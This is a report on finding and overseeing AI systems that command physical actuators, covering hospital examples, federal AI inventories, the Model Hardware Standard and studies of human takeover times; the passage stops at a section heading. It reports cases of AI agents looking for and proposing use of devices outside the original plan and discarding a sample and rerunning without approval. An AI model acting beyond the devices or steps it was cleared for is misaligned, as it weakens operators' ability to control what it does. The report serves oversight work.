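# Identifying and governing AI systems that take unmediated physical actions

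## What counts as an AI system that takes unmediated physical actions?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes an unmediated physical action when it controls a machine and neither a person nor a separate safety device can stop a bad command before the machine carries it out. AI systems increasingly steer vehicles, move robot arms, set the dose a pump delivers and adjust the airflow of buildings. Many installations have a person or device that can stop a bad command, but without one, the model's mistake becomes a movement, a dose or a change of air pressure. Engineers have long automated machines with fixed programs, whose behaviour a person can largely work out in advance, but an AI model learns its behaviour from data, and its output is hard to predict in situations unlike that data.

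An actuator is a part, such as a motor, valve, heater, pump or brake, that turns a command into a physical effect. An actuating AI system is one whose output can reach an actuator, whether or not the system has a robot body.

### From camera to motor

Suppose a technician tells a laboratory robot arm to put a rack of tubes in the incubator. The execution path is the chain between that instruction and the arm's movement, running from sensor data through model output, software and controller to the actuator.

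Cameras capture images of the bench, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's posture. Many of the newest robots send both to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and instructions in words directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, writes such a model as π(Aₜ | oₜ). Here oₜ is the model's input at time t, which consists of the images, the instruction and the state of the robot's body. Aₜ is a "chunk" of future actions, and π gives the probability of each possible chunk given that input. Some robots have another model above the VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's arrangement, in which a reasoning model plans the steps of a task and tracks progress while the VLA controls the robot's movements.

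The model nearly always outputs a target position. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe how that position becomes a force. The model issues targets 5 to 50 times a second. A low-level controller, the joint servo, runs up to 1,000 times a second, comparing the target with the joint's actual position and speed and converting the error into torque. Faster control loops below it set the motor current.

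A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs movement in chunks because it is too slow to compute each servo target separately. One pass through the model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, but the servos need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. Each chunk therefore covers half a second to two seconds of movement, and the arm executes one chunk while the model computes the next. New camera images don't affect a chunk that is already under way.

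Suppose a model outputs actions in one-second chunks and takes 300 milliseconds to compute each chunk. If a hand enters the workspace just after the camera captures a frame, the model may not respond for 1.3 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 65 centimetres in that time. The servo is little help in the meantime. Zhang and Deng explain that it cannot distinguish an intended contact from an obstacle, and that it pushes harder as the error grows until something yields or a limit trips.

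A safety controller is separate from the servo and much simpler. It takes signals from its own sensors, such as a laser scanner, a door switch or a stop button, and slows the arm or cuts power to the motors when a signal crosses a fixed limit. Its logic contains nothing about tubes or incubators. Not all arms have a safety controller, and a visitor might not be able to tell whether one is present by looking at the bench.

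### What can stop the command

An unmediated action is a physical action that no person or independent mechanism can stop or change before it takes effect. To classify an action, one follows the command along the path and checks whether a person or independent mechanism could intervene.

That definition excludes a log or an alarm that arrives after the valve has opened, because it cannot stop the action. It also excludes a second opinion from inside the same AI model, because an independent check must sit outside the model. Even an outside mechanism can fail to meet the definition in practice. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a safety layer that relies on the same camera as the model it guards. If a pallet blocks the camera's view, the layer may confirm the model's mistake.

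The term "unmediated" applies to individual actions, so one machine can take both mediated and unmediated actions. For example, a delivery robot may have a scanner that stops it before it hits someone, but nothing that stops it from unlocking the wrong medicine drawer.

The definition also doesn't require a body, unlike the common terms "embodied AI" and "physical AI". *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) defines its subject as AI that is grounded in the physical world and learns through perception and action, and places it in the overlap between classical robots and software agents. It adds that the term is partly a marketing device. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) likewise defines "physical AI" by its embodiment, although its examples extend to energy and utility systems.

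A search for robots would miss a program that tunes a building's ventilation, which may run on a rented server a thousand kilometres away and can change the air pressure in an operating theatre. Conversely, a legged robot that photographs gauges and files a report is easy to notice but has fairly limited physical effects. Its walking is a physical action, and it can trip someone, but its gauge readings don't control any valves.

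### Six systems in one hospital

A hypothetical hospital with six AI systems shows how much a system's body and its reach can differ. The table gives each system's path and check as the staff would first describe them.

| System (illustration) | Path from model to physical effect | What can stop a command |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor delivery robot | Route and speed go to the wheel motors | A laser scanner with its own link to the brakes |
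| Patient-repositioning robot | Movement targets go to the arms that turn a patient in bed | A nurse at the bedside with a stop button |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | A learned glucose forecast sets the dose, and the pump delivers it | A fixed maximum dose in the pump's own firmware |
| Ventilation optimiser | Setpoints (target values for airflow, pressure and temperature) go to the building controller, which moves fans and dampers | Nothing |
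| Laboratory agent | A language model writes commands for a liquid handler and a robot arm | A door switch that halts the arm; nothing for the liquid handler |
| Ventilator adviser | Recommended settings appear on a screen, and a clinician enters them | The clinician |

The first five systems all send their output to an actuator without a person passing it on, but they differ in what checks, if any, that output must pass. The ventilation optimiser and the liquid handler act unmediated, although neither looks much like a robot. The delivery robot, which staff would probably name first, has a mechanism that guards against its most obvious danger. The pump is only partly checked, because its firmware blocks a dose above the maximum but a wrong dose below it goes straight into the patient. Whether the repositioning robot acts unmediated depends on whether the nurse can react before the arm completes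 its movement, which is a matter of reaction times and attention ("Can a person check the command in time?").

The ventilator adviser, by contrast, only displays its advice on a screen. The clinician has more than a veto, because no setting changes unless someone enters it. If everyone is called away, the ventilator keeps its current settings, whereas the repositioning robot's arm keeps moving when the nurse looks away. Bad advice can still injure a patient, so the adviser needs review as medical software, focused on the quality of its advice and of the clinician's judgement. Exponent similarly distinguishes surgical robots that help with targeting or positioning, which can leave the decision with the clinician, from those that initiate or execute clinical actions, which need different validation and a different fallback plan. A software update that let the adviser change the ventilator's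 settings directly would put it in the same group as the repositioning robot, possibly with no visible change at the bedside.

Exponent recommends the six levels of automation, first used for road vehicles, for describing such differences. At Level 2 a human remains responsible for control, while at Level 4 the system handles both the task and the fallback within defined conditions. The levels are useful for allocating responsibility, but they do not show whether a command is unmediated, since a Level 4 vehicle may or may not have a separate device that can apply the brakes.

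### Hard borders

Rule-based machines, such as thermostats and welding arms that repeat one program, control actuators without anyone approving each command. Such machines can kill, and they need safeguards, but they contain no AI model. A workable test is whether a learned model's output changes what the actuator does while the system is running. The hospital's pump meets this test because a learned forecast, rather than a fixed formula, sets the dose. Both kinds of machine can cause the same injuries, so ordinary machine safety requirements should stay in force for both. The reason to treat AI separately is that a model's commands can be hard to foresee, to varying degrees. A fixed program whose thresholds a learned model rewrites every night should count as AI for this purpose.

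Suppose the ventilation optimiser lost its connection to the building controller and sent work orders to technicians instead. An order to close damper 14 would then go to a person who can see the damper, knows the building and may refuse, so the system would no longer count as unmediated. The case for excluding it weakens as the orders get terser and the technician has less discretion, until the technician is in effect an actuator. It fails altogether if the work-order software can also dispatch jobs to machines.

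The third borderline case is a person who approves actions by habit. A clinician who has accepted the ventilator adviser's last two hundred suggestions may enter the next one without reading it. Strictly, the action is still mediated, because the clinician can stop it. Stanford Law School offers a better standard, which is that oversight requires sufficient information, time, training and authority, and that a nominal supervisor offers little protection if intervention is practically impossible. Habitual approval is harder to detect than a practical inability to intervene, so organisations do best to record such a check as claimed but unproven until they have evidence that people sometimes refuse.

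### Hazard, harm and risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, which means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of that harm. For the repositioning robot, the hazard is a powered arm against a frail body, the harm might be a broken rib, and the risk depends on how often the arm presses too hard and how serious the resulting injuries are. Padding the arm lowers the risk but does not remove the hazard.

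Reliability figures are easier to interpret when these terms are kept separate. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most mistakes injure nobody. If, for illustration, one mistake in a thousand caused an injury, that robot would injure someone every ten days on average. The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of risk, which also depends on what the robot's arm is holding and who is near it.

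Physical errors tend to take effect faster than errors in text. A wrong sentence usually has no effect until someone reads it, whereas Stanford Law School notes that an error in a physical system can become motion before a person has had the chance to examine it. Physical errors are also harder to undo. A clinician can treat the effects of an insulin overdose but cannot take the insulin back out. Physical errors also affect bystanders, such as the visitor in the corridor, who never chose to use the delivery robot and has no output to check. Accidents can happen without malice or a broken part. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it does not predict that the glass will slide.

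The contrast has exceptions on both sides. A software agent can delete records beyond recovery without moving anything, and a bad ventilation setpoint may take many minutes to matter, which leaves time to notice it. Perlo and colleagues also cite several reports of more industrial injuries after the introduction of AI-controlled robots, although this timing alone does not show that the AI caused the increase.

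### Deployment in 2026

Most robots are not AI systems in the sense used here. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), put the number of working industrial robots at 5 million in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. IFR uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition, which requires a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes and does not mention AI. Rachman and colleagues describe most deployed robots as single-purpose industrial units, and Parada notes that most either run fixed programs or have a remote human operator.

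For robots used outside factories, IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, the category closest to the hospital's delivery robot. Manufacturers also sold 8,400 surgical robots. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry.

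Humanoid robots attract the most attention, but estimates of their numbers differ. For 2025, IFR counted about 7,000, including only machines taller than 140 centimetres, while Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 of all sizes. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) found over 22,000 shipments, while WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global.

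The two firms differ more sharply on use. Counterpoint assigned over 60% of shipments to entertainment, data production and research, while Smart Analytics Global assigned over 70% to industrial and commercial applications. Differing categories may explain part of the gap, since a robot rented out to perform at a shopping centre could count as either entertainment or commercial use. Counterpoint later counted over 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of the year, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Theme parks, shops and reception desks drove the growth, while factory and warehouse work remained at the proof-of-concept stage.

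Shipments are a poor measure of unmediated action. IFR notes that humanoids often still need a human at remote controls, and these totals do not count ventilation optimisers.

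## How does an organisation find the systems it has?

An organisation has to search its own premises for AI systems that move things, because sales figures don't show which ones it has. It needs two searches. In the first, someone asks each department what AI it uses and records the answers in an inventory. In the second, someone lists the fans, pumps, robots and valves and works out which programs can command them. Both searches should find every AI system that moves things, so a system that turns up in only one reveals a gap in the other.

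### Starting from AI

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for organisations to have a mechanism for inventorying their AI systems, and to resource it according to their risk priorities (item GOVERN 1.6). ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, includes a control for documenting the data, tools, computing and people that an organisation's AI systems depend on. Both leave organisations to decide how to search for their systems.

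The US federal government's inventory is a well-documented example. Every year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, collects a list of AI uses from nearly every agency. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines each entry as a "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its mission. Agencies must list uses in development, in a pilot and in operation, and those they have retired since the previous inventory. They must include AI embedded in other products and AI from outside suppliers, and when in doubt they should include a use. A federal hospital would therefore have to list the insulin pump, even though it didn't buy the pump as an "AI system".

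The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not submit AI inventories, and other agencies leave out AI inside national security systems. Basic and applied research is also exempt unless it aims at an application for the agency's own work, the AI already controls or significantly influences an outcome for individuals, or the agency has agreed to move it into operation. OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively by certifying that they exist. These include drafting documents, sorting email, planning travel routes and generating code.

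The laboratory agent from the hospital illustration could be missed here. If the laboratory does basic research, the agent may fall under the research exemption. If it was acquired as a coding assistant, someone could tick "generating code" and never mention the liquid handler that runs the code. Agencies must still report any high-impact use individually, but that helps only if someone has already noticed that the code moves a machine. High-impact AI is the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

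OMB lists 23 fields that may apply to any use, and nine more for deployed high-impact uses. The general fields cover topics including the problem the AI should solve, the supplier, the training data, personal information and the demographic variables in the model. Agencies describe the system's outputs in free text, but none of the 32 fields requires them to say whether those outputs control a machine. For the ventilation optimiser, one agency might write "recommended airflow setpoints" and another "changes to fan speed". Both answers would be acceptable, but only the second reveals an actuator. Anyone who wants to count the actuating systems has to read every description and guess at the vague ones.

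OMB's list of fields includes a multiple-choice field called "AI Classification" but doesn't give its options, so the guidance leaves it unclear whether an agency could choose robotics or equipment control. Even a detailed set of AI types would be a poor substitute for asking directly about physical action, because the same type of model, such as computer vision, can be used to sort photographs or steer a cart.

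OMB asks whether a use has an "appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". Agencies answer by multiple choice, and only for high-impact uses in full deployment. They need not answer for a robot in a pilot, even though it can hit someone just as hard as a deployed one. The answer also doesn't include what the fail-safe is, so an agency could give the same answer for a laser scanner wired to the brakes and for a supervisor with a telephone.

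#### What the 2025 results show

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports a rise of nearly 70% from 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a total of 3,611 and says the number more than doubled. The two outlets probably used different versions of the 2024 count, since a 70% rise implies about 2,100 uses that year and a more than twofold rise implies fewer than about 1,800.

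NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase, if FedScoop's growth figure is right. It listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed in a major way. She attributed the jump to new reporting requirements and to feedback on the 2024 submission, after which NASA included research and development uses that it had previously left out. If NASA's use was about the same in both years, its 2024 list contained roughly one in 24 of its uses.

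A short inventory is therefore weak evidence that an organisation has little AI. An entry is better evidence that a system exists, since an agency has little reason to invent one, but the entries overstate what is running today. FedScoop found that agencies had retired about 9% of the listed uses and that most were still in development or pilots. Some agencies also failed to keep the required identification numbers, which makes it hard to tell a new use from an old one under a new name. High-impact uses made up 12% of the total, so the fail-safe question applied to about 430 entries at most.

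An organisation could use most of OMB's form and add the question "Which machine, if any, acts on this output without a person passing it on?" That would help with the systems people report, but not with those that go unreported because no one thinks of them as AI.

### Starting from the equipment

The equipment search starts at an actuator and follows the execution path backwards. The searcher finds the controller that commands the actuator, lists everything that can write to that controller, and checks whether a learned model produces any of those writes. A "write" here is a command that changes something, such as a new setpoint, rather than a request that only reads a measurement.

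The natural place to begin is the asset register for operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Facilities engineers and medical-device technicians usually keep these registers for maintenance, so a fan is listed whether or not AI controls it. But a register often describes a machine as it was when installed, so it may omit a learned model added by a later software update.

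Purchasing and maintenance records can fill some of that gap, though the order for a ventilation optimiser may not contain the word "AI". More likely signs are a subscription for "energy optimisation", a contract for remote support, a work order to fit a network gateway in the plant room, or release notes that describe a pump as "adaptive" or "predictive". None of these proves that a model controls anything, but each gives the searcher a supplier to ask.

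Network traffic shows which programs are actually sending commands. Many industrial protocols distinguish reads from writes in the message itself. In Modbus, an old protocol still common in plants, each message carries a function code that shows whether it reads or writes a value. A monitor that receives a copy of the traffic can therefore list which computers write to which controllers. Engineers generally prefer this passive listening to active scanning, because some older controllers crash when a scanner probes them. But passive listening misses commands that travel over a local cable, and it may not be able to read encrypted messages. A recording made in March will also miss a program that sends commands only during heatwaves.

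The most useful record is the list of accounts and programs that are allowed to write to each controller. Unlike a record of traffic, it covers commands they could send but haven't yet. It also depends less on how suppliers describe their products. A supplier may call its product a dashboard, which suggests that it only displays data, even though the product's account can close a damper.

Such a list can be hard to compile. *Model Hardware Standard*, a blog post by the software company noze, describes a laboratory bench at Carnegie Mellon University with three instruments, each controlled in a different way. A scheduler ran the robot arm by checking a folder and reading any job files it found there. The liquid handler accepted commands only through Windows scripting. The plate reader, which measures the samples, had no programming interface, only buttons on a screen. On a bench like that,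 any program that can save a file to the folder may be able to move the arm, but it would not appear in a list of controller accounts. Some older controllers have no accounts and accept commands from any computer on their network, so the list has to include every computer on that network.

### How the hospital's systems would turn up

The table applies both searches to the six hypothetical systems.

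| System (illustration) | Search from AI | Search from equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor delivery robot | Found; staff name it first | Found in purchasing and maintenance records |
| Patient-repositioning robot | Found if the ward thinks of it as AI and not as a powered bed | Found in the medical-device register |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | Probably missed; staff see a pump | Pump found, but its learned forecast missed unless someone asks the maker how it sets the dose |
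| Ventilation optimiser | Probably missed; the hospital bought it as an energy service | Found; the supplier's account can write to the building controller |
| Laboratory agent | Found, perhaps as a coding assistant with no mention of equipment | Missed if the search stops at building and medical equipment; found if it includes laboratory computers |
| Ventilator adviser | Found; clinicians use it openly | No write access to the ventilator, which supports the claim that it only advises |

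The pump is the hardest system to find. Its forecast, dose calculation and motor are all inside one device, so it may send nothing over the hospital's network and need no account on any controller. A patient may also arrive wearing a pump that the hospital didn't buy. Staff would have to ask patients about these pumps on admission.

An organisation can easily find the delivery robot but still record it badly. If the entry reads "robot, with laser scanner", a reviewer may assume the scanner also protects the medicine drawer. A register should therefore list each actuator separately, here the wheels and the drawer lock, along with whatever can stop it.

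The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many systems both searches missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose a group of hospitals finds 20 actuating systems by starting from AI and 30 by starting from equipment, with 12 systems on both lists. The AI search then found 12 of the equipment search's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all systems, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The two lists together contain 38 different systems, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The calculation assumes that being easy to find in one search does not make a system easier to find in the other. In practice, a large robot is easy to find in both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the number of undiscovered systems is probably at least 12.

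### Screening questions

The person who looks after a machine can usually answer most of what a first screening needs:

1. Which programs, accounts or devices can send this machine a command, or change a value that it acts on?
2. Does a learned model produce any of those commands or values, including inside the machine's own software?
3. Once the model has produced its output, which person or separate device could stop the command before the machine acts?
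4. What else could the same login or connection control, even if no one uses it that way today?
5. Who can change the software remotely, and how would staff here find out?

If a learned model produces any of the commands, the system belongs on the register as an actuating AI system. If no one can name what would stop a bad command, the organisation should record the action as unmediated until someone demonstrates a check. "I don't know" is a common and useful answer, particularly about software inside a purchased machine, and the organisation should then ask the supplier in writing.

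### How a system gains reach after registration

A register describes a system as it was when someone filled in the form. A new permission, update or cable can give the system another actuator a week later. Connecting software to machines used to be slow because each instrument had its own interface and specialists had to write a separate program for it, but this work is becoming much quicker.

On 27 August 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification through which AI agents operate physical devices. Anthropic developed it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. MHS works with other companies' models as well as Anthropic's Claude. According to Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026), the aim was to avoid tying scientists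 to one vendor. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* says that MHS cuts the time needed to integrate devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

The central component is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. An MHS driver reduces each device to simple read and write commands, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The driver also announces the device in a standard format, so that agents and devices can find each other across a network without a purpose-built translator.

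An agent that finds an unfamiliar robot arm needs facts that the code may not contain, such as the arm's weight. Users add these facts as tags in ordinary language, either by writing the tags themselves or by letting an AI agent interview them about the equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Anthropic says this file contains everything an agent needs to know to operate the device.

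The agent can then send commands through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools), type them at a command line, or write code files that combine many driver commands. Code files suit long jobs and jobs that are too fast for the model to reason about at each step. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched through a camera how the beam moved, until it understood the effect. It then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser with a single command.

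Software could operate laboratory instruments before MHS. As noze points out, the SiLA 2 standard has existed for that purpose since 2018. MHS adds a description of the device that a language model can read and act on. In the hospital, that could turn an ordinary software assistant into an actuating system in an afternoon. A technician writes a driver for the centrifuge, and the assistant finds it on the network and can then spin samples. The hospital has bought no new AI, and its inventory still lists the assistant as a "coding assistant".

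An early test came close to this when Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory-automation company, connected MHS to its own platform. When a camera detected bubbles in a tube held by the robot arm, noze reports, the system scanned the laboratory for other connected devices and sent staff a chat message proposing to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge. A person could still refuse, but the agent had looked for another machine by itself, and a register listing only the devices in the original plan would then have been out of date.

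#### Are the enforced limits an independent check?

The limits in the reference file could count as an independent check if they work outside the model. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), an account by a quantum-computing company that tested the standard, says that MHS enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. If that is right, a heater with a limit of 60 degrees will not heat to 90 even if an agent requests it.

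The limits may be wrong, because the numbers in the file may come from a hurried user or from an interview that an AI agent conducted. If the agent writes 600 instead of 60, the driver will enforce 600. It's also unclear who can change the limits later. In its press release, QuEra (2026) says that agents operate within them "by default", so there may be exceptions. Outsiders cannot yet check either point against the standard, because Anthropic had published neither the specification nor a written security model when noze checked on 29 August 2026. Until Anthropic publishes them, an organisation should record these limits as a claimed check and test them on its own equipment.

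### What the early tests found

QuEra builds quantum computers that control atoms with lasers. A knock or a blocked beam can push a laser off its exact frequency, and the machine then stops until someone restores the frequency, or "relocks" the laser, which takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes. QuEra gave the problem to Claude on a test rig with roughly $0.7 million of hardware. According to noze, four instances of Claude divided the work. One proposed a change to the recovery script, one wrote it, one ran it on the live laser and one read the log. They repeated this loop hundreds of times overnight, unattended.

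The result was a fixed script with no AI in it. QuEra then disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, and the script restored it in 695 of 700 trials. It took at most about 14 seconds and never reported success when it had failed. All five failures had the same cause in the rig. The laser also slipped by itself 43 times during the pilot and recovered automatically each time. An earlier script, which four specialists had written by hand, worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*. QuEra says the older script took two to three weeks of work, while Digital Trends and noze say it took months.

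These results are better evidence for the script than for leaving an agent in charge of equipment. QuEra says its engineers reviewed every step, and the laser specialist more than once caught the agent pursuing something that looked right but was wrong. During the overnight runs, much of that review presumably came after the laser had moved. noze adds that Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware. Claude also often stopped to wait for confirmation before steps it judged even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle until morning. QuEra preferred that to an agent with too little caution.

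QuEra also had Claude tune the laser, and here the model keeps adjusting it while it runs. The agent adjusted 12 interdependent settings, measuring the noise after each change, and cut residual frequency noise by a factor of five. On a separate instrument that the agent could not influence, its settings matched an experienced specialist's and removed a resonance that the specialist had missed. Some candidate settings made the laser lose its lock. The system detected and reversed every one of them, but only after they had taken effect. Reversing a bad setting is a reasonable safeguard for a laser on a test rig, but it would not protect a patient from a bad dose.

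Genentech, a biotechnology company, used MHS to automate a standard test for the amount of protein in a sample. The test requires a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader to work together. noze describes how Claude searched for the best speed for transferring each of two liquids. Claude chose about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a protein solution, and the company's experts found both values reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

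Claude could not solve a problem with bubbles on its own. Viscous liquids foam, which upsets both the volume the machine draws up and the sensors that measure the liquid's level. When this caused an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. People had to explain that the cause was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude then applied this advice for the rest of the run. Anthropic cites the episode as evidence that the model's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. Every retry may have been within the device's limits. A limit on speed or volume does not stop an agent from repeating a permitted action that makes the problem worse.

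Cristian Ponce, Tetsuwan's chief executive, told the journal *Nature* that pipetting robots need very specific instructions about a liquid's viscosity, the speed of drawing it up and the position of the pipette, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*. Connecting the machines does not provide that knowledge.

The Carnegie Mellon team ran the only published test of whether MHS blocks unsafe operation. Writing the drivers and the software to coordinate the bench took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical supplier's installation. Anthropic says that MHS does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface, but the team included its plate reader, which had only on-screen controls. An agent may therefore be able to operate a machine that has no programming interface.

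The researchers then created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved. This is a good result, but the sample is very small. Even if the faults had been chosen at random from all possible faults, a guard that stopped only 61% of them would still block all six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). All six also concerned the state of the equipment. The researchers did not test a plausible but wrong command, such as the right plate with ten times the right volume, which could be the more dangerous error in a hospital laboratory.

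In the experiment, the agent's first run used too high a concentration and produced poor data. The agent discarded the plate, lowered the concentration, ran the experiment again and accepted the new result without human intervention. The laboratory lost one plate. If the plate had held an irreplaceable patient sample, discarding it would have been a physical action that needed a check.

### Which event should trigger registration

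An organisation should register a system when someone first gives it write access to a controller or actuator, before it sends a command. Purchase is too early, because the ventilation optimiser then looks like an energy contract and the laboratory agent looks like office software. Waiting for formal deployment would have missed the most active period at QuEra, when an AI agent operated a live laser night after night to produce a script that contains no AI. A yearly survey is too slow, because a team can connect a bench of instruments in eight hours.

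Write access also has the practical advantage that someone usually has to grant it. The engineer who creates the account, opens the shared folder or installs the driver can ask for a register entry first. If an agent can discover devices, the entry should cover every machine on the part of the network that the agent can reach, including any that staff add later. The organisation should also ask for a register entry again when an existing account gains access to another actuator.

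The rule does not fit AI inside a sealed product, because no one at the hospital gives a pump's forecasting software permission to run the pump's motor. For such products, the trigger has to be either the device's arrival on the premises, including on a patient, or any software update that changes how the device selects its actions.

Laboratories often rearrange their instruments, and researchers who have to fill in a long form each time will find ways around it. The entry required for write access can be four lines long: the system, the machines it can command, the person responsible, and what can stop a bad command. A longer review can be reserved for systems whose last line is empty or doubtful.

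## Can a person check the command in time?

The last line of the register entry records what can stop a bad command, and many organisations will enter a job title there. Whether the person in that job can stop the command depends on when they see it and how long they have to refuse it.

"Human oversight" can mean four things. A person may approve each command before the machine carries it out, as the clinician does with the hypothetical hospital's ventilator adviser. They may approve a plan or task, such as a laboratory protocol, and let the machine work through the steps. They may supervise a machine as it moves and intervene if necessary, like the nurse with a stop button. Or they may review the records afterwards.

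Human approval of a command or plan is the only check that happens before execution. A supervisor can stop a movement that has already begun, which helps if the dangerous part comes late. A later review can at best prevent future accidents.

Approval of a plan covers only what the plan states. Suppose a technician approves a protocol with 96 liquid transfers, and the laboratory agent then hits an error and retries with different settings. Nobody has approved the retries, and in Genentech's test the retries made the bubbles worse.

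### How many commands a person can approve

If a system issues n commands an hour and a person needs t seconds to judge each one, an hour of operation takes n × t ÷ 3,600 hours to review. A system that commands a robot 10 times a second issues 36,000 commands an hour. At 5 seconds each, a person would need 50 hours to review them.

Bundling the commands helps, but not enough for a reviewer to keep up. If the robot's model outputs movement in one-second chunks, an hour of movement contains 3,600 chunks. A reviewer who takes five seconds per chunk and never rests can approve 720 an hour, so approving all 3,600 takes five hours. The robot would have to stand still for five seconds before each chunk.

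The table applies the formula to the hospital. The rates and review times are invented.

| System (illustration) | Commands per hour | Seconds to judge one | Review time per hour of operation | What a person could approve instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor delivery robot | 36,000 | 5 | 50 hours | Destinations, permitted corridors, each opening of the medicine drawer |
| Patient-repositioning robot | 3,600 | 5 | 5 hours | Each turn, before it starts |
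| Closed-loop insulin pump | 12 | 5 | 1 minute | Target glucose range and maximum dose |
| Ventilation optimiser | 160 | 60 | 2 hours 40 minutes | Permitted range for each room |
| Laboratory agent | 600 | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | The protocol, and the disposal of any sample |
| Ventilator adviser | 4 | 60 | 4 minutes | Each setting, as now |

Having enough total time to check the commands is necessary but not sufficient. Checking the pump's doses would take only one minute an hour, but someone would have to approve one every five minutes, day and night, and the patient needs to sleep.

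People can therefore approve goals, zones and limits, as well as rare steps that can't be undone. A person could approve each opening of the medicine drawer, because it happens only a few times an hour and the robot can wait. A mechanism has to check force, speed and collision avoidance, because those commands come too fast for anyone to read. Liu and Liu (2026) similarly propose that AI in clinical care should be under human control where intervention can affect the outcome, and that a machine's authority should be limited according to how recoverable its failures are. Their proposal is conceptual and still needs empirical testing.

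### How quickly and how well supervisors take over

Much of the evidence on supervision comes from driving simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour and take back control when prompted. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for the same drivers when they had been reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds. There was no emergency, so the drivers responded at their own pace and could probably have been faster.

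Faster decisions can be worse, however. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached a blocked lane. Drivers given 5 seconds decided sooner, but their decisions were generally worse.

These drivers all received a warning, but a supervisor who gets none has to notice the fault first, which is often harder. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave 24 people two tasks to do by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system dealt with engine faults. Participants were also supposed to catch the faults that the system sometimes missed. They caught about 82% of these when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the engine did well in both conditions.

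People who only watch can also start to miss more as time passes. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth asked British servicemen to watch a pointer that moved one step a second and to press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped two. They caught roughly 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly 75% in the second, and did no better for the rest of the two-hour watch. The engine watchers worked in half-hour sessions, which may be why their performance didn't decline.

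People are worse at detecting failures that rarely happen, so a more reliable machine is harder to supervise. An organisation that improves its model may therefore make the human supervisor less likely to catch the remaining errors.

Whether a nurse can check the hospital's repositioning robot in time depends on how fast its arm moves. Suppose the arm starts to injure the patient 5 centimetres beyond the intended position. At 10 centimetres per second, it travels that distance in half a second, before most nurses could see the problem and press the button, so the movement is unmediated. At 1 centimetre per second, the nurse has five seconds, which is enough for someone watching the arm but perhaps not for someone adjusting a drip. The register should therefore record the arm's speed.

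### The Tempe crash

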